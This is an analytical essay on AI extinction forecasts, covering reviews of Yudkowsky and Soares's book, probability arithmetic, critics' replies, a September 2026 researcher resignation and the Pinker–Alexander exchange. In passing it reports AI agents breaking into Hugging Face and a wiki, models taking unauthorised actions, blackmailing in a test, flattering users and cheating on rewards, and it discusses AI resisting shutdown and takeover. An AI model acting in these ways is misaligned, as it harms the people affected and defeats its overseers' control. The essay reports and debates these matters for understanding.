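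They mostly disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares over the claim that humanity gets only one try. Collier thinks this claim depends on a fast takeoff, meaning a sudden jump from AI weaker than people to AI far stronger. If progress is gradual, researchers can study systems that are almost dangerous and learn from their mistakes with them. Even in the scenario *AI 2027*, several competing AIs become more capable and more power-seeking over some years, which gives people chances to catch them. Yet the book gives fast takeoff two sentences in its introduction. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of her review that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff.

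He has a point, because however gradually AI improves, there must be a first system that could win a war against humanity. An AI that knows it would lose has a reason to behave well, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do once it could win. In their online answers, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine people enslaving young dragons. Whether the dragons grow up quickly or slowly, once they are adults they "look at each other and nod and then roast you".

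However, gradual progress would still give people more evidence and more time. Kraus suggests people could use AIs of moderate ability to help with safety research, have cheap models monitor the stronger ones, and tighten security at the laboratories from which Sable escapes. None of these measures is certain to work, but to be 95 per cent sure of doom, someone must be nearly sure that all of them together will fail, and the book's argument for this is mostly by analogy.

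The effect of such doubts is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose that somebody has built a superintelligence with present methods. Everyone then dies if four things are true:

- its goals differ seriously from the ones its makers intended;
- nobody finds and corrects the error in time;
- the AI's goals lead it to act in ways that would kill everyone;
- humanity fails to stop it.

Let each probability assume that the earlier statements on the list are true. The probability of doom is then the product of the four.

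| Probability of each statement | Probability that all four are true |
|---|---|
| 99% | 96% |
| 95% | 81% |
| 90% | 66% |
| 80% | 41% |
| 70% | 24% |
| 60% | 13% |
| 50% | 6% |

A reader who gives each statement a probability of 80 per cent should therefore think that humanity will probably survive. If she also gives a 15 per cent chance that nobody builds a superintelligence, her p(doom) is about 35 per cent, the top of the moderate range. Without that 15 per cent chance, giving each statement 70 per cent produces a p(doom) of 24 per cent, close to the median answer of the AI safety leaders polled in February 2026. To reach 95 per cent, she would need to give each statement almost 99 per cent.

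The blogger Bentham's Bulldog did a similar calculation in his review of the book. He gave a 90 per cent chance that someone builds superintelligent agents, 30 per cent that they don't turn out safe by default, 30 per cent that further work doesn't fix them, 40 per cent that early disasters don't make people stop, and 80 per cent that the AI can then defeat humanity. The product is 2.6 per cent. He still found this figure appalling, since it means he is more likely to die this way than in a car crash.

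### Why the authors reject the multiplication

Yudkowsky calls this method the multiple-stage fallacy. His favourite example, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, is a 2015 article in which the forecaster Nate Silver listed six things Donald Trump had to do to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50 per cent chance. Multiplying these gave Trump less than a 2 per cent chance of winning the nomination, which he went on to win. Yudkowsky thinks people make three mistakes when they multiply like this. They forget that if the early stages have happened, the later stages are probably likelier too. They are reluctant to call any stage 99 per cent likely, even when it is. And they overlook other routes to the same result.

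*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) similarly claims that the method gives answers that are systematically too low, though its author was only 75 per cent confident of being largely right. *What are the odds?* (2025) gives an example in which humanity has four ways to avoid doom, each with an even chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all four fail is 6.25 per cent. But two of the ways, aligning AI and overseeing it, overlap because aligned AI is partly a means of oversight. If the failure of alignment raises the chance that oversight fails from 50 to 75 per cent, the chance that all four fail rises to about 9.4 per cent.

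That is one and a half times as high, but still far below 95 per cent, and this kind of correction can add only so much. The probability that four statements are all true can't exceed the probability of the least likely one. If a reader thinks each statement is 80 per cent likely, the probability of all four is at most 80 per cent, however closely they are connected. Getting from there to 95 per cent requires showing that there are other routes to extinction, or that 80 per cent is too low for every one of the four. Yudkowsky and Soares believe they have shown the second.

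They can also apply the same calculation to survival. Soares has argued that doom is the default outcome and that survival requires several things to go right. If it requires four things, each with an even chance, the probability of survival is 6 per cent and that of doom is 94 per cent. The arithmetic can't settle the matter, because it gives a high or a low probability of doom depending on whether survival or doom needs the long list of conditions. But a reader who isn't sure which description is right should settle on a probability somewhere between the two.

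Alexander accepts as reasonable the objection that the case for doom depends on many uncertain steps. But he finds it hard to choose honest probabilities for those steps that multiply to less than a 5 to 10 per cent chance of the full nightmare within a decade, so the objection doesn't justify dismissing the danger altogether.

Some defenders say that critics of the authors' confidence have missed the point. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* says that the book argues for its thesis, that if anyone builds superintelligence with modern methods, everyone will die, and not for believing that thesis with more than 90 per cent probability. This is a fair description of most of the book, and a reader could find the reasoning strong and still put the probability at 30 per cent. But Yudkowsky and Soares have both put the odds above 95 per cent and gave the book an unqualified title, so their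 confidence is part of what they were asking people to accept.

### What the reviewers made of it

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* became a New York Times bestseller. Penguin's page for the British edition quotes the actor Stephen Fry calling it the most important book he has read for years. Its page on Libby, a library app, quotes the blogger Tim Urban, who wrote that it "may prove to be the most important book of our time". MIRI (2025) announced in October that the New Yorker had put the book on its list of the year's best books so far. Huntington (2026) wrote in a medical journal for family doctors that the book's tone was "not shrill".

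Several journalists were more interested in the authors' certainty than in their reasoning. Steven Levy of WIRED asked both men whether they expected superintelligence to kill them personally, and both promptly said yes. Samuel took their argument more seriously, but she couldn't hold it in mind alongside the case that AI is a normal technology to which society will adapt. She compared the experience to the drawing that looks like a duck or a rabbit but never both, and concluded that these were two worldviews rather than two sets of arguments. Her comparison describes the extremes well, but it leaves little room for people with a p(doom) of 10 or 20 per cent, who give some weight to each side, as she found so hard to do. The headline on her article was about "the AI doomers", although she noted in the text that many researchers worry about extinction without sharing Soares's confidence.

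Hostile reviewers thought the authors had mistaken fiction for forecasting. Adam Becker, who reviewed the book for The Atlantic, accepted that they were sincere but considered them useful idiots for the AI industry, which benefits when people believe its products might become all-powerful. Mind Matters' *Fearing the Terminator, Missing the Obvious* (2025) divided Silicon Valley into doomers and accelerationists, such as Sam Altman and Elon Musk. But Altman had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and Musk had wanted to pause AI development that year. Most researchers in the AI Impacts surveys wouldn't fit either group.

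The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, criticised AI safety circles in general for treating the arrival of superintelligence as "an article of faith". He imagined a biologist convinced that someone will soon bring back the dinosaurs, whose colleagues laugh him out of the room because he can't say how. It is reasonable to ask people who say superintelligence is close to explain how it will be built. The objection has less force against Yudkowsky and Soares's main claim, which is about what would happen if anyone built it. A biologist could be right that a living tyrannosaur would be dangerous without knowing how to make one.

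The most detailed reviews mostly came from people who accepted that the danger was serious but rejected the book's confidence. Kraus called Yudkowsky's 99.5 per cent estimate premature but thought even a small chance of extinction was arguably too high. Bayesian Investor's review, *If Anyone Builds It* (2025), recommended the book's first part to anyone who wasn't at least mildly worried about AI, and promised a separate post on how the book looked overconfident. Transformer's *Book Review* said the book should be a wake-up call but complained that it was a chore to read.

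These reviewers usually took care to separate the authors from other worried people. Shariatmadari's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025), in the Guardian, compared Yudkowsky's estimate with the median of 5 per cent in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Shariatmadari added that researchers who had thought a lot about the question gave a median of 9 per cent, and wondered if Yudkowsky's far higher figure came from "hysterical monomania" or from unusually thorough thinking. The median among those researchers was still much closer to the survey's 5 per cent than to Yudkowsky's 99.

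Other readers expected the book to speak for the whole field. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was written by someone who had been impressed by the eminent researchers who signed the 2023 statement and was excited that the founder of AI safety would now explain what worried them. The book disappointed him. Someone in his position who knew nothing else about the subject might easily conclude that those researchers had no better reasons for concern.

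Alexander explained why moderates and MIRI don't try harder to sound alike. He calls himself "a boring moderate", with a p(doom) below 25 per cent, and says that most people in AI safety see a chance of perhaps 5, 15 or 30 per cent that AI turns against humanity. Moderates think a cautious message keeps academics, companies and governments willing to listen to them. MIRI's staff think the public is tired of hedging and might act if told plainly that they were going to die. He wrote that each side believes what it says and also thinks its own message is better publicity.

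### "Unfalsifiable stories of doom"

In November 2025, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) used the book to answer the AI safety movement as a whole in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They wrote that the movement had no standard argument, but that Yudkowsky was its central figure and his book came closest to a canonical case. They run Mechanize, which builds training environments for AI agents and aims to automate all work, so they would lose a great deal if governments adopted the treaty the book proposes. They began by admitting that their critics say their work will destroy the world.

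Barnett and colleagues mainly object that no observation could count against Yudkowsky and Soares's theory. Yudkowsky and Soares predict what a superintelligence would do, and when today's chatbots behave well, they reply that companies trained the chatbots to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could be equally suspicious of a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office. He might be planning to poison everybody, but nobody should think so without specific evidence. They also complain that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee that language models would be so easy to make friendly, and afterwards said that their theory had always allowed for such models.

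Barnett and colleagues found little evidence in the book, and they thought the evidence on its website counted against its argument. Yudkowsky and Soares cite several cases as signs that AIs have alien drives, including a model blackmailing people in a test, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and ChatGPT flattering its users into delusions. Barnett and colleagues reply that people also blackmail and flatter one another, and that Hitler was human.

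They also reject the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can change only genes, which contain none of what an animal learns during its life, whereas training directly adjusts every connection in an AI's network. They think training is more like bringing up a child. If everyone around a child thinks lending money at interest is wrong, the child will very probably think so too.

Finally, they expect AI to become safer by trial and error, as cars and aeroplanes did. They place Microsoft in the middle of the wide range between a powerless AI and one that could conquer the world, since nobody could easily shut the company down but it can't exterminate humanity. AIs in this range would reveal their faults while people could still correct them. The three conclude that the book's method is closer to theology than to science, because it uses long chains of reasoning about "nonexistent, idealized,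 ultrapowerful beings" that end in salvation or extinction. Their comparison is about a way of arguing, whereas Andreessen, who had called the movement a cult, was describing a way of living. They also warn readers against dismissing Yudkowsky and Soares merely by calling them religious leaders.

S.K.'s LessWrong post *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* replied to the essay point by point. S.K. argued that no existing model could survive without people or take over the world, so the fact that nobody has caught one seriously trying is weak evidence about models that could. S.K. also said some model behaviour does look alien, citing a version of ChatGPT that became obsessed with spirals and got users to post about them. Even human drives would not be very reassuring, S.K. added, since ordinary Germans came to support the Nazis.

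Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay made some stronger points. One wrote that engineers write a simple scoring rule and let the algorithm adjust the connections, rather than setting an AI's values by hand, and that such a rule would easily fit in DNA. Another argued that an AI could be dangerous without having alien goals, because a single human with that much power would be dangerous too. A third thought it silly to demand experiments on systems that don't exist yet, when the claim is that the danger appears only once they do.

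Someone there also defended Barnett and colleagues, denying that Yudkowsky deserves credit for predicting the way today's AIs cheat. Researchers had already seen similar cheating in 1998, two years before he founded his institute, when they trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for moving towards the goal but forgot to punish it for moving away, so it rode in circles.

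The charge of unfalsifiability is partly right. Nobody can test what a superintelligence would do until someone builds one, and the book says little about what people should see beforehand if its forecast is wrong. But the charge applies equally to the forecast that trial and error will keep working on AIs strong enough to defeat humanity. Evidence that can't decide between the two forecasts is a reason to be unsure of both, as was Cegłowski's comparison with alchemy.

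Barnett and colleagues don't discuss moderate estimates. The Effective Altruism Forum commenter who had most wanted a stronger version of the argument acknowledged that Yudkowsky and Soares are its most prominent advocates. But the commenter objected that the two are widely known to be eccentric, and that many people who fear AI doom would present the argument differently. The defender who had brought up the bicycle agreed that refuting the book doesn't refute the AI safety community's views.

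## September 2026: an insider's estimate of more than 10 per cent

Critics of Yudkowsky and Soares could point out that both were nearly certain of doom and neither was building AI. In September 2026 a research leader at Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent. His estimate was close to those many researchers give in polls, though it covered a much shorter period. If people ridiculed AI doom mainly because those best known for predicting it were so certain, he should have escaped most of the ridicule.

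### From Tuesday to Thursday

On the evening of Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician little known outside the industry, had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a company trains a model on enormous amounts of text, images and code. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* quotes much of his thread. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the end of the decade. He said this was not a marketing stunt, and that executives who sounded sensible in the press expressed fear in private.

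Coxon gave no probability. About an hour and a half later, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, wrote "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. In a second post, which HuffPost Greece reproduces, he said the risk from present models was low. He was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and said it was happening faster than Anthropic had expected.

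Hubinger's "more than 10 per cent" is a minimum, so he may have meant 12 or 40 per cent, but most people who repeated the figure treated it as 10. He was speaking for himself, as Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* pointed out, and Anthropic has not adopted the estimate.

Other staff agreed that same evening. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* quotes Samuel Marks, who works at Anthropic on how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Within three days Zeteo, a left-wing news site, had listed eight people who had backed Coxon. Three worked at Anthropic, two at OpenAI and one at Google DeepMind, and two had left Google DeepMind. Business Today's *AI doomsday fears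 return* reports that the New York Times saw an internal Anthropic chat in which one employee wrote that "Jacob took the group chat public" and another replied that this was a good thing.

On Wednesday Coxon told Anderson Cooper of CNN that there was no risk of extinction "right now". He said the worst current models could do was hack into something and perhaps damage infrastructure, because they weren't intelligent enough to outsmart humanity.

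That evening the BBC's *Newsnight* asked Geoffrey Hinton about Hubinger's figure. He said nobody knew how to make a sensible estimate, because people had never before created beings that might soon be smarter than them. But he said it would be "very foolish" to put the risk as low as 1 per cent, and that 10 per cent seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", as NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports. The presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, checked that he had really said this about AI killing all humans. He said yes, and she replied, "Wow... oh my God."

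When she asked how it could happen, Hinton said there were so many ways that it wasn't worth speculating. When she insisted, he mentioned designing viruses, launching cyberattacks, and causing chaos just by talking to people. The number he was judging was someone else's, and it was low by his standards, since his own impression in 2024 had been above 50 per cent. He also said he now expected the danger within about ten years, having once thought it was 30 to 50 years away.

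### Alarm on television and in Congress

Reporters in the White House briefing room laughed in March 2023 when Peter Doocy quoted Yudkowsky, but hardly anybody laughed at Hinton. Even on The Poke, a British humour site, *Victoria Derbyshire's eye-opening response to the threat posed by AI to humanity* (2026) said that Derbyshire's reaction surely spoke for everyone, and most of the posts it collected were frightened or angry. The financial journalist Paul Lewis did joke that people shouldn't ask AI to solve global warming, since the easiest way would be to exterminate humans.

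Coxon's thread had more than 115 million views by Wednesday evening and 165 million some days later. A senator cited the thread within 15 hours and a state governor within 16, according to Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a partisan newsletter. More than twenty members of Congress called for action, according to 虎嗅网's *研究员辞职警告AI可能毁灭人类 背后理性主义亚文化浮出水面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a critical essay. Both writers thought Coxon was getting far too much deference, which gave them some reason to make the response look large.

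Some of the people who took the warning seriously mocked the insiders for helping to cause the danger, rather than for believing in it. Zeteo's editors wrote a sarcastic comment for each name on their list. They asked whether it wasn't Hubinger's job to lead the creation of a plan, since he leads alignment science. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, had written that stopping AI from killing everyone was literally his day job, and the editors remarked that he evidently never figured out how.

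### Prophets and apostles again

Other writers reused the religious mockery that Andreessen and others had aimed at Yudkowsky. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) began with Coxon's resignation and used later headings such as "The prophet" and "Yudkowsky's Apostles". Duncan described the rationalists, the movement that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, as having incubated salvation stories and abusive experiments. The Chinese version includes his account of a December 2025 ceremony in a Berkeley concert hall, where nearly 500 people, many of them employees of organisations that build AI or try to restrain it, listened to a 28-voice choir while the chandeliers went out one by one.

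Duncan's portrait has some relevance to Coxon, who mixed with rationalists in London and had read Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* at school. But even a perfectly accurate account of that group would not show how likely AI is to kill people. In the Chinese version, Duncan allows that Coxon may be sincere, and ends with a demand that would be sensible whatever probability Hubinger had given. He argues that the people who assess AI companies and the people they assess belong to one small circle of friends, so the public needs compulsory declarations of interest and outsiders who can repeat the tests.

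Cal Newport made the same connection more neatly in a New York Times column. He argued that leading AI figures who talk in apocalyptic tones needn't have seen evidence that the rest of us haven't, because rationalists have always talked about AI this way. The journalist Jesse Singal, who donates to effective altruism, a related movement, calls this "the weirdo argument" in *Will AI Kill You?*. He agrees that many of these people are odd but thinks that is no reason to discount their claims. He found it especially silly that Newport held up the Chinese government and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, as calmer judges, since Huang has more to lose from a slowdown than almost anyone.

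Newport is right that an insider's alarm isn't proof of secret evidence. Coxon produced no document or hidden incident. When WIRED asked him if Anthropic was cutting corners, he answered, "No, not yet." His complaint was that competition would eventually force companies to cut them. But his old beliefs don't fully explain why he changed his mind about staying, because he had held them while working on pretraining for three years, and a friend had failed to talk him into safety work. He says he changed his mind because of the speed of progress, the growing difficulty of monitoring the models and the pressure to race.

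Huang first objected on Thursday 10 September, at a Goldman Sachs conference. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia CEO Reportedly Dismisses Anthropic Exec's AI Doomsday Warning As ‘Outlandish’* reports that, according to an investor who was there, Huang called Coxon's comments "deeply untrue" and arrogant. At the same event, Huang forecast three to four trillion dollars of spending on AI infrastructure by 2030. By the time of Hong (2026), *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, he was speaking of "doomsday narratives" and "a 0% chance". Two days later he said "Enough predictions", which Scribner (2026), *Enough predictions*, used in its headline.

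Huang's zero per cent is also a prediction, and a more certain one than Yudkowsky's 99.5 per cent, which leaves one chance in 200 that he is wrong. Huang may only have meant extinction by 2030, as Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026) suggests, which is much easier to defend. In September he also criticised Hinton's 10 per cent figure, saying that "just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific". Hinton later told the Guardian that he hadn't been predicting anything. According to DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋：AI灭绝人类的概率，是10%到20%*, he compared it to being told that a car has a 10 per cent chance of overturning. You wouldn't get in, and the figure is meant to convey that the danger is serious.

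Coxon's estimate was moderate, but it still drew dismissal and ridicule. Huang treated 10 per cent as a doomsday story, an Irish columnist used it for a joke about pensions, and the Issues & Insights editorial listed Coxon among failed prophets.

### How much of it was about Yudkowsky

Only two of these five critics based their objections to the estimate on Yudkowsky or his movement. Duncan built his case on Yudkowsky, and Newport built his on the movement that Yudkowsky founded. Philip Ball, a science writer who thought the whole panic misguided, gave Yudkowsky's book one sentence in Prospect, as evidence that such warnings were not new. Josh Marshall, the founder of Talking Points Memo, published a long sceptical post there that mentioned neither Yudkowsky nor the book. Huang's reported attacks were on Coxon, Hinton and the heads of AI companies. The five include the most prominent opponents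 of the estimate, but they are far too few to generalise from.

Headline writers reported the claim more accurately than they had reported Soares's pension. Of eleven English-language headlines about Coxon's or Hubinger's statements, nine kept the word "could", the other two gave a percentage instead, and none said that AI *will* kill everyone. Tom's Hardware also kept "more than" in *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, but Maxwell (2026) dropped it from Hubinger's estimate in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*.

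The worst distortion was the headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, which combined Hubinger's number with Coxon's date and so attributed to Coxon an estimate that neither man had given. The article itself attributed the number and the date correctly. 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026) also credited Coxon with the 10 per cent. The change of date matters because, if the risk in Hubinger's forecast were the same every year, 10 per cent over ten years would be about 4 per cent over the four years to the autumn of 2030.

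### Marcus and Marshall

Gary Marcus, a psychologist who Weiss-Blatt had said in 2023 was not a doomer, thought that Coxon was exaggerating what AI was likely to do soon. But he found Coxon's account "disconcerting (and plausible)" as a first-hand view of how people at the two companies think. He presented it alongside a warning from the mathematician Terence Tao that AI is causing mathematicians to stop sharing their work, a much smaller harm that Tao thinks has already begun. Marcus also said that most insiders who fear extinction know very little about the fields they expect to cause it, such as biology.

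That objection applies to the estimate of more than 10 per cent. Hubinger's expertise in how models behave helps him judge whether a superintelligence would have the wrong goals, but it helps much less in judging whether a virus could kill everybody. Hinton's reluctance to give Derbyshire an example shows the same gap. A believer can answer that people can expect a chess program to win without knowing which moves it will play, but that answer assumes that killing everyone, like winning at chess, is possible with enough skill.

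Marshall quoted Marcus with approval and was harsher about the estimates. He imagined the staff of the AI companies introducing themselves by their numbers ("I'm an under 10% guy") and compared such talk to a late-night dormitory conversation. Other technologists objected to Hubinger's figure in similar terms, including Gold (2026) in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*. But Marshall also criticised left-leaning writers who had reflexively said that the companies were just trying to scare people. He concluded from the warnings that developers are rapidly building something that often does things they didn't intend, and he called this scary and dangerous.

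Marshall thought human extinction was a "wildly unhelpful prism" even if the risk was real, because so many outcomes lie between that and a good future. His example was an AI that takes over the electricity grid of the Pacific Northwest and locks everyone out. People can picture that, ask how likely it is, and decide whether developers are building such a system faster than they can learn to control it. He did not need a p(doom) to make this argument, and would probably have objected just as much to an estimate of 2 per cent.

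### The marketing reading

The critics whose views were furthest from those of the worried researchers thought the warning served the companies. In *I don’t believe AI will kill us all* (2026), the journalist Kat Tenbarge called apocalyptic proclamations a "tried-and-true way to build market hype" and to influence regulation. She received many messages from anxious readers, some of whom couldn't see why anyone would boast that their industry might end humanity.

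In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) lists three answers that cynics give to those readers. The first is that an AI clever enough to kill everyone must also be clever enough to do office work. The second is that newspaper coverage of extinction leaves less space for plagiarism or water use. The third is that if AI is that dangerous, governments may let only a few large companies build it.

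In the strongest version of this reading, the staff are sincere, and their sincerity helps the marketing work. A company that sells itself as the careful one attracts people who fear the technology. Their fear implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful, and they own shares that will be worth more if investors agree. The company has no reason to contradict them, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Coxon resigned. Ball argues along these lines that technology companies have cultivated a myth of geniuses whose creations are beyond everyone else's understanding, so successfully that "they now seem to believe this myth themselves".

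Coxon's denial is therefore weak evidence, since somebody doing marketing would deny it too. His resignation is better evidence. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He kept his OpenAI shares, though. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that when a Stanford professor, Robert Reich, asked him in November why he hadn't given them up, Coxon answered "I like money, bro" and agreed that the shares were "blood money". This makes him look worse as a moralist, but it doesn't suggest he was promoting Anthropic, because he owned part of its main rival and had just said publicly that the rival took the danger less seriously.

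Hubinger and Marks are harder cases, since both still worked for Anthropic. But Hubinger had written that his employer had no plan for aligning the thing it was trying to build, which is an odd sentence to offer to future shareholders. Whether such warnings pay depends on what governments do. Suppose that they make investors value a company 10 per cent more highly, and also add a probability *p* of rules that would halve its value. The company gains only if

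1.1 × (1 − *p*/2) > 1,

that is, if *p* is below about 18 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they show that the hype explanation works only if executives are confident that hardly anyone will act on the warning. Coxon had floated a temporary ban on improving the abilities of AI models, which would have hit the largest companies first. That also makes the thread a poor instrument for protecting them from smaller rivals.

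Alexander adds that the heads of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that researchers who don't work for AI companies are just as worried. The AI Impacts survey supports him on the second point, since most of its respondents were academics. This rules out the idea that the industry made up the fear to sell its products, though companies may still find the fear useful now.

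David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, suspected a political campaign. The Wall Street Journal published its story 18 minutes before Coxon's first post, and within 15 minutes three professional advocates of AI regulation had shared the thread. The newsletter that passed on Sacks's argument added that a fund associated with Jaan Tallinn, who had led an early investment in Anthropic, had also supported two of the advocates' organisations. It conceded that no document shows Tallinn directing a post.

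Some of this is true and not very sinister. Coxon told the Journal that he decided to leave on his own and then took advice from friends and people in AI safety, who quickly spread the news (*The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, the Journal's profile as reprinted in Hindustan Times). Newspapers normally write up exclusive interviews beforehand. Help from existing advocates explains why the thread started so fast, but three advocates can't account for 165 million views.

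### The diversion reading

Ball also objects to where attention goes. He writes that AI is already filling the internet with rubbish, using work without permission and displacing jobs, and that none of these harms requires a machine that could wipe out humanity. He quotes Jack Stilgoe, a science policy researcher at University College London, who warns that regulators who plan for "a future fantasy" will neglect the technology in front of them. The linguist Emily Bender complained about whom reporters treated as experts. She said they met industry insiders, both enthusiasts and doomers, with wide-eyed belief and put critics in the "sceptics box".

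Reporters could divert attention in this way even if everyone they quoted was honest, so Coxon's sacrifice doesn't answer the charge. The coverage gives the charge mixed support. Bender is surely right that few journalists asked how Hubinger had arrived at his figure. But coverage of the extinction warnings also reported harm that AI had already done. LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* reported that OpenAI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had hijacked a German wiki and broken into the website Hugging Face. The Journal's *Researcher quits leading AI company over fears technology could ‘kill us all’* described the same break-in and noted that in February Anthropic had dropped a promise to halt development if it couldn't control the risks. The extinction coverage didn't bring the same attention to data centres' energy use or the theft of artists' work, which Ball also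 had in mind.

*Nature* made the diversion argument in 2023 against a statement that contained no probability, and Ball made it in 2026 against an estimate of more than 10 per cent. A lower estimate would not have persuaded critics who hold this view.

### What else had changed

The contrast between the laughter of 2023 and Derbyshire's "oh my God" doesn't show that people listen to 10 per cent and laugh at certainty, because too much else had changed in between. By September 2026 people could read about several AIs that had ignored their makers' wishes, something listeners in 2023 had to imagine. The Hugging Face attack had happened in July. Anthropic disclosed that month that its own models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, and Britain's AI Security Institute separately reported that another Anthropic model had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet,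 as Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* recounts.

The systems were also far more capable. RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji* notes that Coxon resigned on the day OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Two days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published an essay on the pace of AI progress, and Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* quotes his call for "extreme caution". In late August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than a hundred other technology companies had signed a letter about preparing for superintelligence. An unknown researcher's estimate of 10 per cent, which might have sounded wild in 2023, might have sounded ordinary that week.

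Ball thought that people believed Coxon and Hubinger because they assumed that the makers of a technology must know best. He seems to be right about that, whether or not the assumption is sound. Coxon's own position was not obviously moderate. He told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of the following year, and that if a doomer is someone who thinks "we're going to die if we don't change what we're doing", he was definitely one, a statement Yudkowsky could also agree with.

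Zeteo's list also included Geoffrey Irving and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, whose reported estimates are about 50 and 70 per cent, or roughly five and seven times Hubinger's minimum. The editors presented both men with the same mixture of alarm and sarcasm as Hubinger. They teased Irving about gambling humanity on a coin toss and Williams about his employer's spending on lobbying against regulation, but they did not call either man a crank for his higher estimate.

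## Pinker and Alexander on whether doom forecasts mean anything

Twelve days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Scott Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a debate about AI doom, and they argued in public for the next two months. Neither man thinks doom is nearly certain. Alexander has put its probability at between a fifth and a third over the years, and Pinker thinks most of the scenarios are preposterous.

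### A duel declined

On 20 September Alexander wrote on X that Pinker had "done enough calling us paranoid and preposterous" and should now defend his position against someone who would push back. In a second post, which Pinker (2026) quotes in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Alexander listed what had angered him. He wrote that Pinker had said, or shared posts saying, that "we're only scared of AI because we're male", that people with "unconventional lifestyles" can't be trusted, and that those who fear AI are paranoid, hold beliefs insensitive to people worried about its nearer risks, and deserve to be laughed out of the room.

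If that summary is fair, most of the posts attacked people. How an AI would behave does not depend on whether a man fears it because he is male, or on whether he lives unconventionally. Only the charge of insensitivity concerns beliefs, and it is about whom they offend, not whether they are true. Pinker answered that he had never called Alexander "paranoid" or a "weird moron", and that "preposterous" described scenarios. Both men could be right, since Alexander complained about insults to "us" and Pinker denied insulting Alexander himself. Alexander's list also mixes what Pinker wrote with what he only shared, which are different offences.

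Pinker declined to debate, writing that he would "delope", as duellists did when they fired into the ground to end a quarrel. He thinks formal debates with an audience vote reduce a complicated question to two sides and reward the best put-down. He had taken part in only one, which Malcolm Gladwell opened by calling Pinker's hair effeminate. Pinker also apologised to Alexander for any inadvertent offence and called his integrity inspiring.

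Alexander replied that he agreed about debates, but hadn't proposed one to find the truth. He thought Pinker's public writing on AI was dishonourable, and he had wanted to read it aloud on a stage and ask "Really? Really?" after each sentence. Pinker used "Really? Really?" as the heading of the first part of his 23 November essay.

### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

Pinker thinks that AI is dangerous and that worrying about AI doom distracts from the danger. According to The Decoder's report on his letter, relayed by the Chinese technology site IT之家, he takes seriously the risks of bioterrorism, cyberattacks, and AI agents that nobody is properly restraining. He wants careful safety engineering, independent oversight, accountability and human control. He concedes that he underestimated how capable language models would become and did not foresee how recklessly companies would release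 them. He adds that many of the people who drove the race to release them came from the community that had been warning about it.

Pinker thinks doom scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire for power. His standard example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that destroys humanity to make more paperclips. In 2022 he mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". He argues that people try to dominate one another because their ancestors competed for rank and mates, and that engineers needn't give a machine the same drive.

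The computer scientist Scott Aaronson published part of that year's argument in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*. In comments on the Alignment Forum's copy, admirers of Pinker's books were dismayed by the phrase about alpha males, because the people he was mocking rely on instrumental convergence, not on any such lust. Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different goals give an AI the same intermediate reasons to stay switched on and to acquire resources. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips will make none if somebody unplugs it and more if it controls a steel mill, so it can be dangerous without pride or malice.

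Pinker's objection still has some force. An AI's reason to avoid being unplugged need not outweigh its other reasons, and companies train their AIs to have others, such as doing what people ask. Someone who expects a catastrophe must also think that training will leave these other reasons too weak to prevent it, and Alexander and Pinker can disagree about that without either misunderstanding intelligence.

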